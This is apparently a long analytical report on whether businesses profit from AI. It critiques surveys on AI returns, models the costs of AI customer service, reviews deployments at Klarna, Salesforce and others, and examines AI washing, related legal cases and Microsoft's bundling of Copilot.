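Consultancies publish the most quoted surveys and also sell help with AI, so they benefit if readers conclude that AI can be profitable but that most firms are using it wrong. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, run from May 4 to June 8, 2026. Tinkoff and Van der Veken lead McKinsey's AI business.

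Thirty-seven percent of respondents said that AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit. The share was about the same in 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding it across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent. The gains could still have grown, because a firm counts once whether AI adds $10,000 or $10 million. But the share that credited AI with at least 5 percent of EBIT and called its value "significant" also stayed flat, at about 6 percent.

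Eighty percent of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. This is compatible with the 37 percent, since an employee can work faster without the firm earning more. The answers to the two questions also differ in reliability, because most people can form some opinion about their own work, but a mid-level manager or an engineer may not know whether AI contributed to EBIT. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but this doesn't correct for AI enthusiasts being more willing to answer a survey about it.

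PwC, which also sells AI consulting, surveyed 4,454 chief executives and published the results in January 2026. Fifty-six percent said AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs in the past year, and 12 percent said it had brought both. At most 44 percent therefore reported a financial benefit, which is close to McKinsey's 37 percent.

The headline numbers overstate the evidence for McKinsey's advice to redesign work around AI. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 "high performers", the group with at least 5 percent of EBIT from AI, had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the 1,429 other respondents. Those shares amount to about 68 high performers and 357 others, so most organisations that redesigned their work were not high performers. About 16 percent were, compared with 2 percent of those that did not redesign. Firms that were already doing well with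 AI may also have been more willing to redesign their work.

About 20 percent of respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. High performers were about three times as likely as others to report this for coding agents, but no more likely for most other tools. This suggests that costs are hardest to control where firms find AI most useful.

Some benefits of AI may not be recorded as a return on it. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. The saving then appears in the software budget, while the cost of maintaining the new program comes later and probably falls on another team's budget.

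The same survey's results are a reason to discount forecasts. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 percent said it had, yet 39 percent expected a reduction in the following year. Executives who forecast productivity gains may also be expecting them too soon.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

The most famous figure on AI returns comes from Project NANDA, a group at MIT. In July 2025, its report *The GenAI Divide* stated that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which news stories soon turned into "95 percent of AI pilots fail". Between January and June 2025, the group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. The findings are therefore about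 much weaker models than those on sale now.

The 95 percent are the organisations that had not got a specialised AI tool into successful use, and most of them had never run a pilot. Of all organisations, 60 percent had evaluated such a tool, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into production.

| Starting from | Share that reached successful use |
|---|---|
| All organisations | 5% |
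| Organisations that evaluated a tool | 8% |
| Organisations that ran a pilot | 25% |

On these figures, 25 percent of organisations with a pilot had succeeded, which is poor but five times the rate the headline suggests. Some of the other 75 percent may still have been running their pilots. A firm can also sensibly run several cheap pilots expecting most to fail.

The report counted a tool as successful if users or executives had reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. This definition was both demanding and vague. A tool that saved a modest amount each month could fail, as could one that nobody had measured, while a tool that lost money could pass if an executive was enthusiastic about it. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate" because they come from interviews rather than company accounts.

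The sample is also too small to support such a precise number. If 3 of 52 randomly chosen organisations had succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would be about 1 to 16 percent. These organisations were not randomly chosen, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The figure also leaves out general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which did better. More than 80 percent of organisations had explored or piloted one, and nearly 40 percent reported deploying it. Deployment doesn't prove a return, but a claim about "AI pilots" should cover the most common kind. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and its report recommends agents that remember and learn, so the project had some interest in showing that existing tools fell short. The study is decent evidence that many firms struggled with specialised AI tools in early 2025, but it is of very little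 help in judging whether a particular tool would pay for itself at the end of 2026.

### Why the figures conflict

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ even more than estimates of what they gain, mostly because researchers define use differently. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites an American example in which 7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services, but 17 percent used it in any business function. A bakery whose owner uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements would count as a user only under the broader definition. The US Census Bureau switched from the narrower question to the broader one in November 2025, so the jump in its figures at that date reflects the new question rather than a rise in AI use.

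Canada kept the narrower question, so the increase in its official results is real growth. The share of Canadian businesses answering yes rose from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2 percent two years later (Agyekum, 2026, *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*).

| What counted as using AI | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any technology on a list, four countries | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
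| Regular use in at least one business function, worldwide | May to June 2026 | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Producing goods or services, US | October 2025 | 10% | Yu and colleagues, from the Census Bureau |
| Any business function in the past two weeks, US | April 2026 | 19.8% | Yu and colleagues, from the Census Bureau |
| Producing goods or delivering services, Canada | Second quarter of 2026 | 19.2% | Agyekum |
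| In production or deeply embedded, large US companies | 2025 | 21% | Yu and colleagues |

The reported share of firms using AI depends on how a survey weights firms as well as how it words its questions. Suppose nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 910 employees does. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work at a firm that does. Yotzov and colleagues weighted firms by employment in three of their four countries, so their 69 percent is closer to a share of employees than a share of firms. For a small business that wants to know what its peers are doing, unweighted figures are more useful, and figures for its own size and industry are better still.

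Estimates of the gain also conflict because better firms adopt AI first. In the British survey, firms that used AI were larger and more productive than other firms and paid higher wages. If users now sell 10 percent more per employee than non-users, but already sold 8 percent more before anyone bought AI, then AI can account for only about 2 points of the gap.

This problem may be worse for firms that buy AI than for firms that build it. Castellacci describes a French study by Calvino and Fontanelli in which both groups were more productive than other firms. After the researchers adjusted for which kinds of firm choose AI, only the firms that developed their own systems still had an advantage. Firms able to build AI are unusual in ways that are hard to adjust for, so this isn't a good reason for an ordinary firm to start building. But the result suggests that a buyer should be sceptical when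 a vendor points out how productive its customers are.

An executive who reports "no effect" in a survey may have missed a worthwhile effect because it was too small to notice. For example, a firm might have 118 employees and $46 million in revenue, the medians in the finance chiefs' survey. If AI raised its sales by 0.7 percent, or $322,000 a year, and the firm kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would earn $64,400 before paying for AI. Licences for all employees at $30 a month each would cost $42,480 a year, leaving a gain of about $22,000.

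But sales rise and fall for many reasons. If they normally vary by about 5 percent from year to year, the firm would need about

$$\left(\frac{2 \times 5}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 204$$

years of figures before the average gain was twice its standard error, even if it knew exactly what average sales would have been without AI. An executive at this firm would quite reasonably tick "no effect". The same executive would also fail to notice a loss of the same size. Surveys of whole firms can therefore rule out large average effects, but they can't tell a buyer whether a cheap licence is worth its price.

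A firm's total can also hide gains from some uses of AI and losses from others. Suppose AI that reads invoices gains a firm $60,000 a year, AI that drafts sales emails breaks even, and an AI support agent loses $50,000. The firm could report a gain of $10,000, although it would gain $60,000 if it dropped the support agent. Castellacci argues that research on AI in firms generally has this weakness, because a firm may use AI in many ways that differ in purpose, technology and novelty. Of the 44 recent studies Castellacci reviewed, only four recorded what firms used AI for, and only six compared AI that firms bought with AI they built.

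The same product can have different results in different firms. In Castellacci's main example, KPMG bought an assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors. KPMG then gave it 200,000 pages of its own records from past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Another firm could buy the same assistant but not the records, so it should not expect the same result. The example comes from a collection of showcase projects and leaves out the cost of selecting and preparing the records.

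Castellacci proposes collecting data on each use of AI separately. This is hard because one licence may serve ten purposes and employees don't record which purpose they are using it for. A firm can still do it roughly for its few largest uses by dividing the licence fee in proportion to use and recording the review time for each. In the example with three uses, even a crude division would probably identify the support agent as the one to fix or drop.

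## Customer service costed from end to end

Customer service is a good application to cost in full because firms already count customer contacts, vendors publish prices, and several large companies have announced results. It also appears to be growing fast, judging by the rise in customer support's share of AI spending on Ramp.

An AI support agent reads a customer's question, looks for an answer in the firm's help articles or records, and replies. If that solves the problem, the firm avoids paying a person to handle it. If the agent can't answer, or the customer asks for a person, an employee takes over and often has to start again. The conversation can also end with the problem unsolved, because the answer was wrong or the customer gave up. Support software may record this as a success, since the customer stopped asking. Some of these customers call the next day, and others stop buying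 from the firm.

### What counts as resolved

Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, costs 99 cents per "outcome", with a base plan of $49 a month that includes 50 resolutions. A resolution occurs when the customer confirms that an answer helped, or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. Intercom therefore charges for a customer who leaves in frustration without saying so. It removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but the rule includes nothing about customers who phone instead.

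Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, but it does when a firm has set up a procedure that ends with a handover, such as collecting a customer's details for an employee. The firm then pays for both the outcome and the employee's time.

Zendesk, a rival, introduced a stricter definition on May 18, 2026. If a customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, an LLM reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent solved the problem. Only conversations that pass count toward the allowance the firm has paid for. This should catch some of the customers who gave up, but a check based only on the text can't detect a later phone call. Zendesk also runs the check itself and earns more when conversations pass.

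A loose definition of "resolution" can make a chatbot expensive. In May 2024, a customer with 14 support staff replied to Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* to complain about the cost of its old chatbot. The customer hadn't changed the bot, but Zendesk now counted about 1,300 resolutions a month, many of them false, against an allowance of 210. The customer expected to pay over $10,000 a year for something its subscription had always included.

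Other vendors charge whether or not the AI succeeds. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* offers a choice of several methods, including a flat $2 per conversation.

| Product | Price | What the firm pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Each resolution or planned handover |
| Zendesk | $1.50 on AWS Marketplace | Each automated resolution |
| Agentforce, per conversation | $2 | Each conversation, whatever the result |
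| Agentforce, per action | $0.10 | Each step, so $0.20 to look up an order |
| Agentforce, per seat | $125 a month | Unlimited use by one employee |

The Zendesk price comes from its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store. Zendesk doesn't publish prices for its new tiers and refers customers to its sales department.

### The cost of one contact

Suppose a firm pays $6 each time a person handles a contact. It buys an AI agent that costs $1 per resolution and resolves half of all contacts. A person handles the other half at $7 each, because the customer has to explain the problem again. The average is 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $7, or $4.00 per original contact.

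Now suppose a fifth of the closed cases come back to a person, at $7 each, and the vendor keeps its fee. That adds 0.5 × 0.2 × $7, or 70 cents, and the average rises to $4.70. In general,

$$C = ap + (1-a)h + arh$$

where $a$ is the share of contacts that the AI closes, $p$ is the price per resolution, $r$ is the share of closed cases that return, and $h$ is the cost of a person after the AI has failed. This is the earlier cost rule with returning customers in place of review.

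The firm could instead write a better help page. If the page prevents 30 percent of contacts and people handle the rest at $6 each, the average cost is $4.20 per original contact, not counting the cost of writing the page. If a fifth of the cases the AI closes return, it costs less than having people handle everything as long as it closes at least 22 percent of contacts, but it has to close 61 percent to cost less than the help page. If it closes only half, it costs less than the page only when fewer than about 6 percent of closed cases return.

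The firm can also use both the help page and the AI, but the saving depends on which questions the page prevents. If it prevents easy and hard questions alike, the AI still closes half of what remains, and the average falls to $3.29. But help pages mostly answer easy questions, which AI is also best at. If the page prevents only questions that the AI would have closed, then out of every 100 original contacts, the AI closes 20 and staff still handle the 50 it can't.

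| Arrangement | Cost per original contact |
|---|---|
| People only | $6.00 |
| AI first, no returns | $4.00 |
| AI first, a fifth of closed cases return | $4.70 |
| Better help page, no AI | $4.20 |
| Both, if the page prevents all kinds of question | $3.29 |
| Both, if the page prevents only questions the AI would close | $3.98 |

The last two rows, which include returns, differ by only 69 cents per contact, but that can decide whether the AI is worth buying. Suppose the firm already has the page in place, handles 100,000 contacts a year and would spend $50,000 a year on connecting the AI to its systems, updating it and checking transcripts. Adding the AI then gains $41,000 a year on the first row's figures and loses $28,000 on the second's. The $50,000 is on top of the charge for using the model, and Clark similarly warns in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*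 that the cost goes well beyond that charge.

The firm should therefore write the page first and see which questions are left. If the firm buys the AI later, the work isn't wasted, because the AI can draw its answers from the same page.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

The contacts that AI can close are usually cheaper than average for a person to handle too. Suppose half of the firm's contacts are easy and cost $4 each, and the other half are hard and cost $8 each. The average is still $6. But if the AI closes only the easy ones, the hard ones cost $9 each, including the extra dollar for starting again. With returns, the average is $5.50, so the AI saves 50 cents per contact instead of $1.30. The help page also saves less, but at $4.80 it is still cheaper than the AI.

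How the vendor charges matters almost as much. At $2 per conversation, the original example costs $6.20 with returns, which is more than using people for everything. At 20 cents for two actions, it costs $4.40. Salesforce says a flat price suits certain repetitive uses but not customers with many different uses. A firm whose AI resolves few contacts should prefer to pay per resolution, because the vendor then bears the cost of failed attempts.

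A per-seat product helps an employee close contacts, so it doesn't have to close any itself. An employee who handles 800 contacts a month at $6 each costs $4,800. Suppose an assistant at $125 a month raises that employee's output by 14 percent, the gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured among support staff with a much older tool. The cost falls to $5.40 per contact, provided the firm has enough contacts to fill the time or can reduce paid hours. That is a smaller saving than in the $4.70 case, but the firm doesn't risk leaving a customer alone with a wrong answer.

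Counting returns misses the customers who leave for good. If 5 percent of the cases that the AI closes lose a customer whom a human agent would have kept, the $1.30 saving disappears once each lost customer is worth more than $52 in future profit. A customer of a bank or phone company is easily worth that much, but a customer of a shop selling phone cases may not be.

The $6 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out customers who come back after an employee has handled their problem. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said repeat issues fell by 25 percent after it introduced an AI assistant. If that is right, the assistant resolved cases at least as reliably as its previous customer service.

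### AI against offshore staff

Many firms already send support work to countries where wages are lower, so their alternative to AI costs much less than $6. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that the cost per resolution for generative AI would exceed $3 by 2030, more than it costs for many offshore employees to resolve a consumer's question. It expects data centres to cost more, vendors to stop subsidising customers, and AI to take on harder questions that use more tokens.

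Suppose an offshore employee costs $3 per contact, or $3.50 after a failed attempt by AI. With the same success and return rates as before, AI at $1 per resolution brings the average cost to $2.60. At $3 per resolution, the average is $3.60, and the firm would do better without AI. The firm that pays $6 per contact would still save an average of 30 cents with AI at $3 per resolution.

The forecast may be too high. Gartner's announcement gives no calculation behind the $3, and the argument about subsidies looks weaker now that Anthropic's accounts have shown that it covers its computing costs on average. At November prices, a conversation with ten short replies costs about 27 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching, if it starts at 1,500 tokens and each exchange adds 600. A vendor that resolves half of its conversations pays for two per resolution, or about 54 cents. A cheaper model would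 cut that to a few cents or less. Longer and harder cases could still raise the cost, as they have for coding agents.

Customer Service Manager's *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong* instead blames vendors and consultants for selling usage-based products to firms that then "consume a lot more than they expect". Its writer works for Sabio, which supplies contact centres and would benefit from being seen as a better partner. Whoever is to blame, a buyer who has signed such a contract still owes the same amount.

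Gartner also predicts that laws giving customers the right to talk to a person will increase the number of contacts employees handle by 30 percent by 2028. The AI may still be worth using. If 30 percent of customers in the $6 example skip the AI, and the rest behave as before, the average cost rises from $4.70 to $5.09. Serving those who skip it costs $6 instead of $7, because they don't have to explain the problem twice.

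### Klarna

Klarna launched its AI assistant in early 2024 and soon said it was doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the company was recruiting people again because the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He blamed too much emphasis on cost and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company hoped eventually to replace its outsourced workers.

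Klarna never stopped using the AI, though many people took this as proof that it had failed. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified the remarks. That month the assistant was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2025). By November, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to a later CX Dive article (2025). A Forrester analyst quoted in that article thought Klarna had "overpivoted".

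Klarna's accounts are a better guide than the count of imaginary employees.

| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Same quarter a year earlier | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | $57 million | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | 28% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | 27% |

Spending has risen since Klarna began hiring again, so the $60 million must be mostly spending that it avoided rather than a cut in what it was already spending. But the business grew faster than spending. Klarna reported that the cost per transaction fell from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025. Dividing later costs by the daily transactions in the results from Klarna (2025) and Klarna (2026) gives about 17 cents in both the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The cost per transaction therefore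 stayed low after Klarna resumed hiring, but it has stopped falling.

The whole drop can't be attributed to the assistant, because the comparison starts about a year before the assistant launched, and the company's growing card business probably brings in small everyday payments that raise few customer questions. The card made up 15 percent of transactions by October 2025. Even so, the deployment has lasted, and outsiders can follow its costs in published accounts.

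### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting it had not properly considered everything relevant to whether it needed the jobs.

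The bank's own figure should have raised doubts, because a drop of 2,000 calls a week was by itself far too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls per person per working day. If a call takes ten minutes, the bot had saved about 330 hours a week, or about nine full-time jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts.

The bank kept using AI in customer service after the reversal. It has an AI agent that connects retail customers to the right support, and in 2026 it was preparing to extend the agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The bank also cut technology jobs in 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, but these were separate from the call-centre jobs it restored.

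Salesforce made a much larger reduction. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI was handling so many of its customers' questions. The company said it had stopped replacing some people who left and had moved hundreds of others to different work. The following month, Benioff said AI in customer service was saving the company about $100 million a year.

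The savings come to $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, much less than a support engineer usually costs. People who moved to sales are still on the payroll, and the savings may not yet cover a full year with the smaller team. Salesforce also sells the AI agent that it credits, so Benioff had an incentive to present the change as a success. The staff reduction is still good evidence that AI took over a lot of work, but it doesn't show that Salesforce saved 4,000 salaries.

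### McDonald's

McDonald's began testing an automated order-taker in a few drive-throughs in 2021. Its chief executive said that year that about 85 percent of orders were accurate and that employees had to help with about a fifth. The company later extended the trial, run with IBM, to more than 100 restaurants, and customers posted videos of absurd mistakes. In June 2024 the company told franchisees that it was ending the trial, and it switched the system off that summer.

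An 85 percent accuracy rate is hard to judge without the rate for employees, who also mishear orders. But saving money at the drive-through is difficult because an error reaches the kitchen within seconds, and if an employee has to listen in to catch it, the restaurant still pays for that person's time. McDonald's also has a good conventional alternative in its app and touchscreens, where customers enter their own orders.

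When the company ended the trial, it said it still expected voice ordering to have a future in its restaurants. It had already signed a wider technology deal with Google, and in March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's plans again included AI drive-throughs. The failure of a system from 2021 is weak evidence of how current models would handle the same orders.

### What separated the deployments that lasted

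Klarna and Salesforce could reduce staffing gradually. Klarna bought much of its human support from outside firms, so it could buy less as the assistant took on more work. Salesforce could leave vacancies unfilled. Commonwealth Bank chose 45 people to dismiss before it had established that their work was no longer needed. Gradual reductions also make mistakes cheaper to correct, since a firm that has cut too far only has to start hiring again.

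How much of the work the AI does also matters. An analyst told CX Dive that Klarna's assistant handled frequent, simple requests, which would help explain why customer satisfaction held steady. The bank's newer agent routes customers to support, where many mistakes lead only to a second transfer. McDonald's had its system take the whole order, and every customer was waiting at the window for the result.

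Some firms keep an employee in charge of each case and use AI to speed up the steps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' experiment remains the best independently measured success of this kind. L'Oréal is a more recent example. Its advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the time per case fell by 64 percent, apparently using the company's own figures. However, a programmer could probably have replaced those 15 screens with a single form, so some of the reduction may come from fixing bad software.

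These are only a few famous cases, and the companies supplied most of the numbers. A firm can get better evidence by sending a random tenth of its customers straight to a person and the rest to the AI first, then counting every contact from both groups over the next two weeks, including phone calls and new conversations. If 1,000 customers who started with the AI need 600 contacts with employees, and 1,000 who started with a person need 1,080, the AI has removed 480 contacts per 1,000 customers, regardless of how many resolutions the vendor bills for.

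## What the AI label does for sellers and customers

When a vendor bills for each resolution, the customer can at least count the resolutions. With many other products, the buyer can't easily tell how much of the work AI does, or whether it does any. Sellers have reason to apply the AI label loosely if it helps them raise money or charge more.

AI washing means overstating AI's role in a product or company. *AI Washing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, covers falsely claiming to use AI, exaggerating how sophisticated it is, and failing to disclose its risks. By 2026 people also used the term for employers who blamed AI for job cuts when they were just cutting costs. A vendor's story about a customer that replaced its staff with AI is therefore weak evidence that the product works.

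### Renamed software and hidden workers

The cheapest way to sell AI is to rename existing software, and the term "AI" is loose enough that a vendor can often do this without clearly lying. In June 2025, Gartner reported that many vendors were also selling existing assistants, chatbots and RPA tools as agents, which it called "agent washing". According to ITPro, Gartner estimated that only 130 agentic products were real, although thousands of vendors claimed to have one.

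That figure depends on Gartner's criteria and is probably far too low for the end of 2026. The same analysts thought models were too immature to pursue complex business goals, which is also out of date. Their observation that many supposed uses for agents don't need one has held up better.

RPA sold as an agent may even be the better product. The script that fetched breast-scan reports beat the agent on every measure, so a firm with stable screens could benefit from RPA it had mistaken for an agent. But it might pay an agent's price for a tool that can't handle changing screens.

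A seller can also have people do the work and credit the software. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2025), sets out such a case against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose shopping app promised to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but prosecutors say its automation rate was effectively zero. They allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the true rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million from investors.

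A business buyer should care whether an AI product relies on hidden staff, even if a shopper whose sneakers arrived might not care who entered the address. Hidden staff make the price hard to sustain. If a contractor paid $6 an hour spends five minutes on each order, each order costs the vendor 50 cents, however many there are. A vendor that charged 20 cents would need investors' money to cover the loss, and its customers would face a price rise or a shutdown when that money ran out. The contractors would also see data that the buyer thought only software would handle. A vendor that openly combines AI with human work and prices it accordingly avoids these problems.

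### What the legal cases establish

An indictment or a complaint contains only allegations. A settlement may include an agency's findings, but the company usually neither admits nor denies them, and no court has tested the evidence.

| Case | Date | What the authorities alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | March 2024 | Finding: it lacked the AI it claimed to invest with | $225,000 penalty, no admission |
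| Global Predictions | March 2024 | Finding: false claims about AI forecasts | $175,000 penalty, no admission |
| DoNotPay | September 2024 | Allegation: untested "robot lawyer" | $193,000 and limits on claims, no admission |
| Founder of Nate | April 2025 | Allegation: people secretly did the AI's work | Still at an early stage in July 2025 |
| Former heads of iLearningEngines | April 2026 | Allegation: mostly accounting fraud | Indicted |
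| Sellers of "Active Listening" | May 2026 | Allegation: deceptive claims about an AI marketing tool | Action announced |
| GenesisAI and its founder | August 2026 | Allegation: false claims about revenue, valuation and demand | Settled |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, brought the first two cases. SEC (2024) found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well, when it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* explains that the SEC is applying the same fraud theories it has long used against companies that misrepresent their technology.

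The SEC has also filed a civil case against Saniger, but he apparently lives in Spain, and Holland & Knight (2025) reported in July that the agency had not managed to serve him with the complaint. The law presumes him innocent of the criminal charges.

DoNotPay did have a chatbot, so its case was about how well the product worked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, charged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed like a human one, and had not employed lawyers to check its legal features. The FTC's final order, approved in January 2025, forbids the company from making that comparison without sufficient evidence. The company also had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting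 or denying the allegations. A buyer can apply the same standard by asking for test results from any vendor that compares its product to a professional.

Some of the 2026 cases are only loosely about AI. iLearningEngines marketed itself as an AI-driven education company, but Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes conventional accounting and securities fraud charges. The complaint in SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) likewise concerns projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. A company that invents customers may still have working AI, so counting every such case as AI washing exaggerates how often regulators have caught fake AI.

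DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the "Active Listening" case as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing action since 2024, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. But thirteen cases are very few compared with the thousands of vendors that Gartner found selling agents. The penalties are also small, and Delphia's came about five years after its misleading statements began. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about a vendor from a clean legal record.

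Advertising reviews may be more useful before a purchase. The National Advertising Division, an American industry body, checks whether advertisements are accurate. Its decisions are not legally binding, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that they create a public record, which a buyer can search.

### AI in the subscription

A vendor can charge customers for AI they hardly use by adding it to software they already depend on and raising the price of the whole subscription. It can do this without exaggerating anything.

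Suppose a firm has 100 employees on an office suite, and an AI assistant would be worth $15 a month to 20 of them and nothing to the rest. If the vendor sold the assistant separately, it could earn at most $300 a month from this firm. If the vendor gives it to everyone and raises the price by $5 a month per employee, it earns an extra $500 a month. The firm is then $200 a month worse off than if the assistant did not exist, but it will probably pay, because moving 100 people to other software would cost much more than the $2,400 a year it loses by staying.

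Bundling can also benefit the buyer. If the assistant were worth $8 a month to every employee, the firm would get $800 of value for the same $500 and wouldn't have to decide who needs a licence. Whether the buyer benefits depends on how many people use the feature, which the vendor can usually see more easily than the customer can.

Microsoft bundled Copilot into its Microsoft 365 home subscriptions in Australia on October 31, 2024. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took the company to the Federal Court. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. A third option, the Classic plan, kept the old features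 at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel.

If all 2.7 million customers had renewed at the new prices, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year. The real figure must be lower, since some people cancelled or found the Classic plan. Even so, the estimate shows how much a company can earn from a default that few customers examine.

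In November 2025 Microsoft apologised for a lack of clarity and offered refunds to subscribers who switched back before the end of the year, according to InDaily's *Microsoft apologises, offers refunds to nearly 3 million Aussies* (2025). The case continued, and Microsoft has since admitted that its two emails and blog post did not mention Classic, but it denies misleading anyone. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), Microsoft argues that new features are the essence of a subscription, and that Classic, which would get no further AI updates, was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were leaving. It also points to a January 2025 blog post that did tell existing subscribers about Classic.

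Maddocks, an Australian law firm, predicts that these arguments will be hard to sustain, because an email that sets out a customer's choices can mislead by omitting a cheaper one. The court had not ruled by late July 2026.

Other regulators have opened similar investigations. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced one in June, over concerns that Microsoft moved people to the more expensive plan by default and explained the change piecemeal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on July 27, and states in *Microsoft* (2026) that it has made no finding.

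All three cases concern home subscriptions. A separate British inquiry into Microsoft's market power in business software is more relevant to business customers. Çıtak (2026), in *Microsoft faces UK investigation over software bundling practices*, reports that it will examine bundling across products including Windows, Teams and Copilot. The inquiry could end with the CMA giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority consider targeted remedies. The CMA (2026) stresses that giving a company this status doesn't assume wrongdoing.

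Customers who knew about the Classic plan could also see that the AI cost A$5 a month, because Microsoft charged A$16 for the Personal plan with Copilot and A$11 for the Classic version without it. When a vendor sells only a version with AI, a firm can't work out that price, and it pays for the AI from its ordinary software budget without making a business case for it.

### What the label earns

The AI label can discourage consumers from buying. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed American adults descriptions of products and services that differed only in whether they mentioned "artificial intelligence". People who saw those words were less willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the products and services less, and the effect was stronger for purchases that seemed risky. The experiments measured what people said they would buy rather than actual purchases, and attitudes may have changed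 as more people have started using AI.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) found a much larger penalty in real purchases. Its field experiment covered more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, the purchase rate fell by almost 80 percent. The chatbot was otherwise the same, so the label alone eliminated most of its sales. But customers who object to a call from a machine may not object to AI in a product they chose.

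Other experiments found that people sometimes prefer AI. Longoni and Cian (2022) found that people favoured AI recommendations over a person's when they cared about practical qualities, such as how well a product worked, but favoured the person's when they cared about pleasure. This suggests that the AI label suits practical products, such as accounting software, better than products bought for pleasure, such as chocolate.

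Investors have more often rewarded the label. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. For about 40 percent of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to the product. Outside databases had often applied the label, so these companies were not necessarily lying. MMC also reported that start-ups with the label raised 15 to 50 percent more in a funding round than other technology companies. The label may not have caused the difference, since real AI companies may have had better prospects or needed more money.

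Sudden changes of name or strategy give cleaner evidence. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it was moving into AI, and its market value rose from $21 million to $148 million in a day. It had no record in AI, so investors can't have been responding to its results there. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) found the same pattern in the dot-com boom. In the ten days around the announcement, companies that took an internet-style name gained about 74 percent beyond what the market would explain. The gain was similar whether or not they did much business online.

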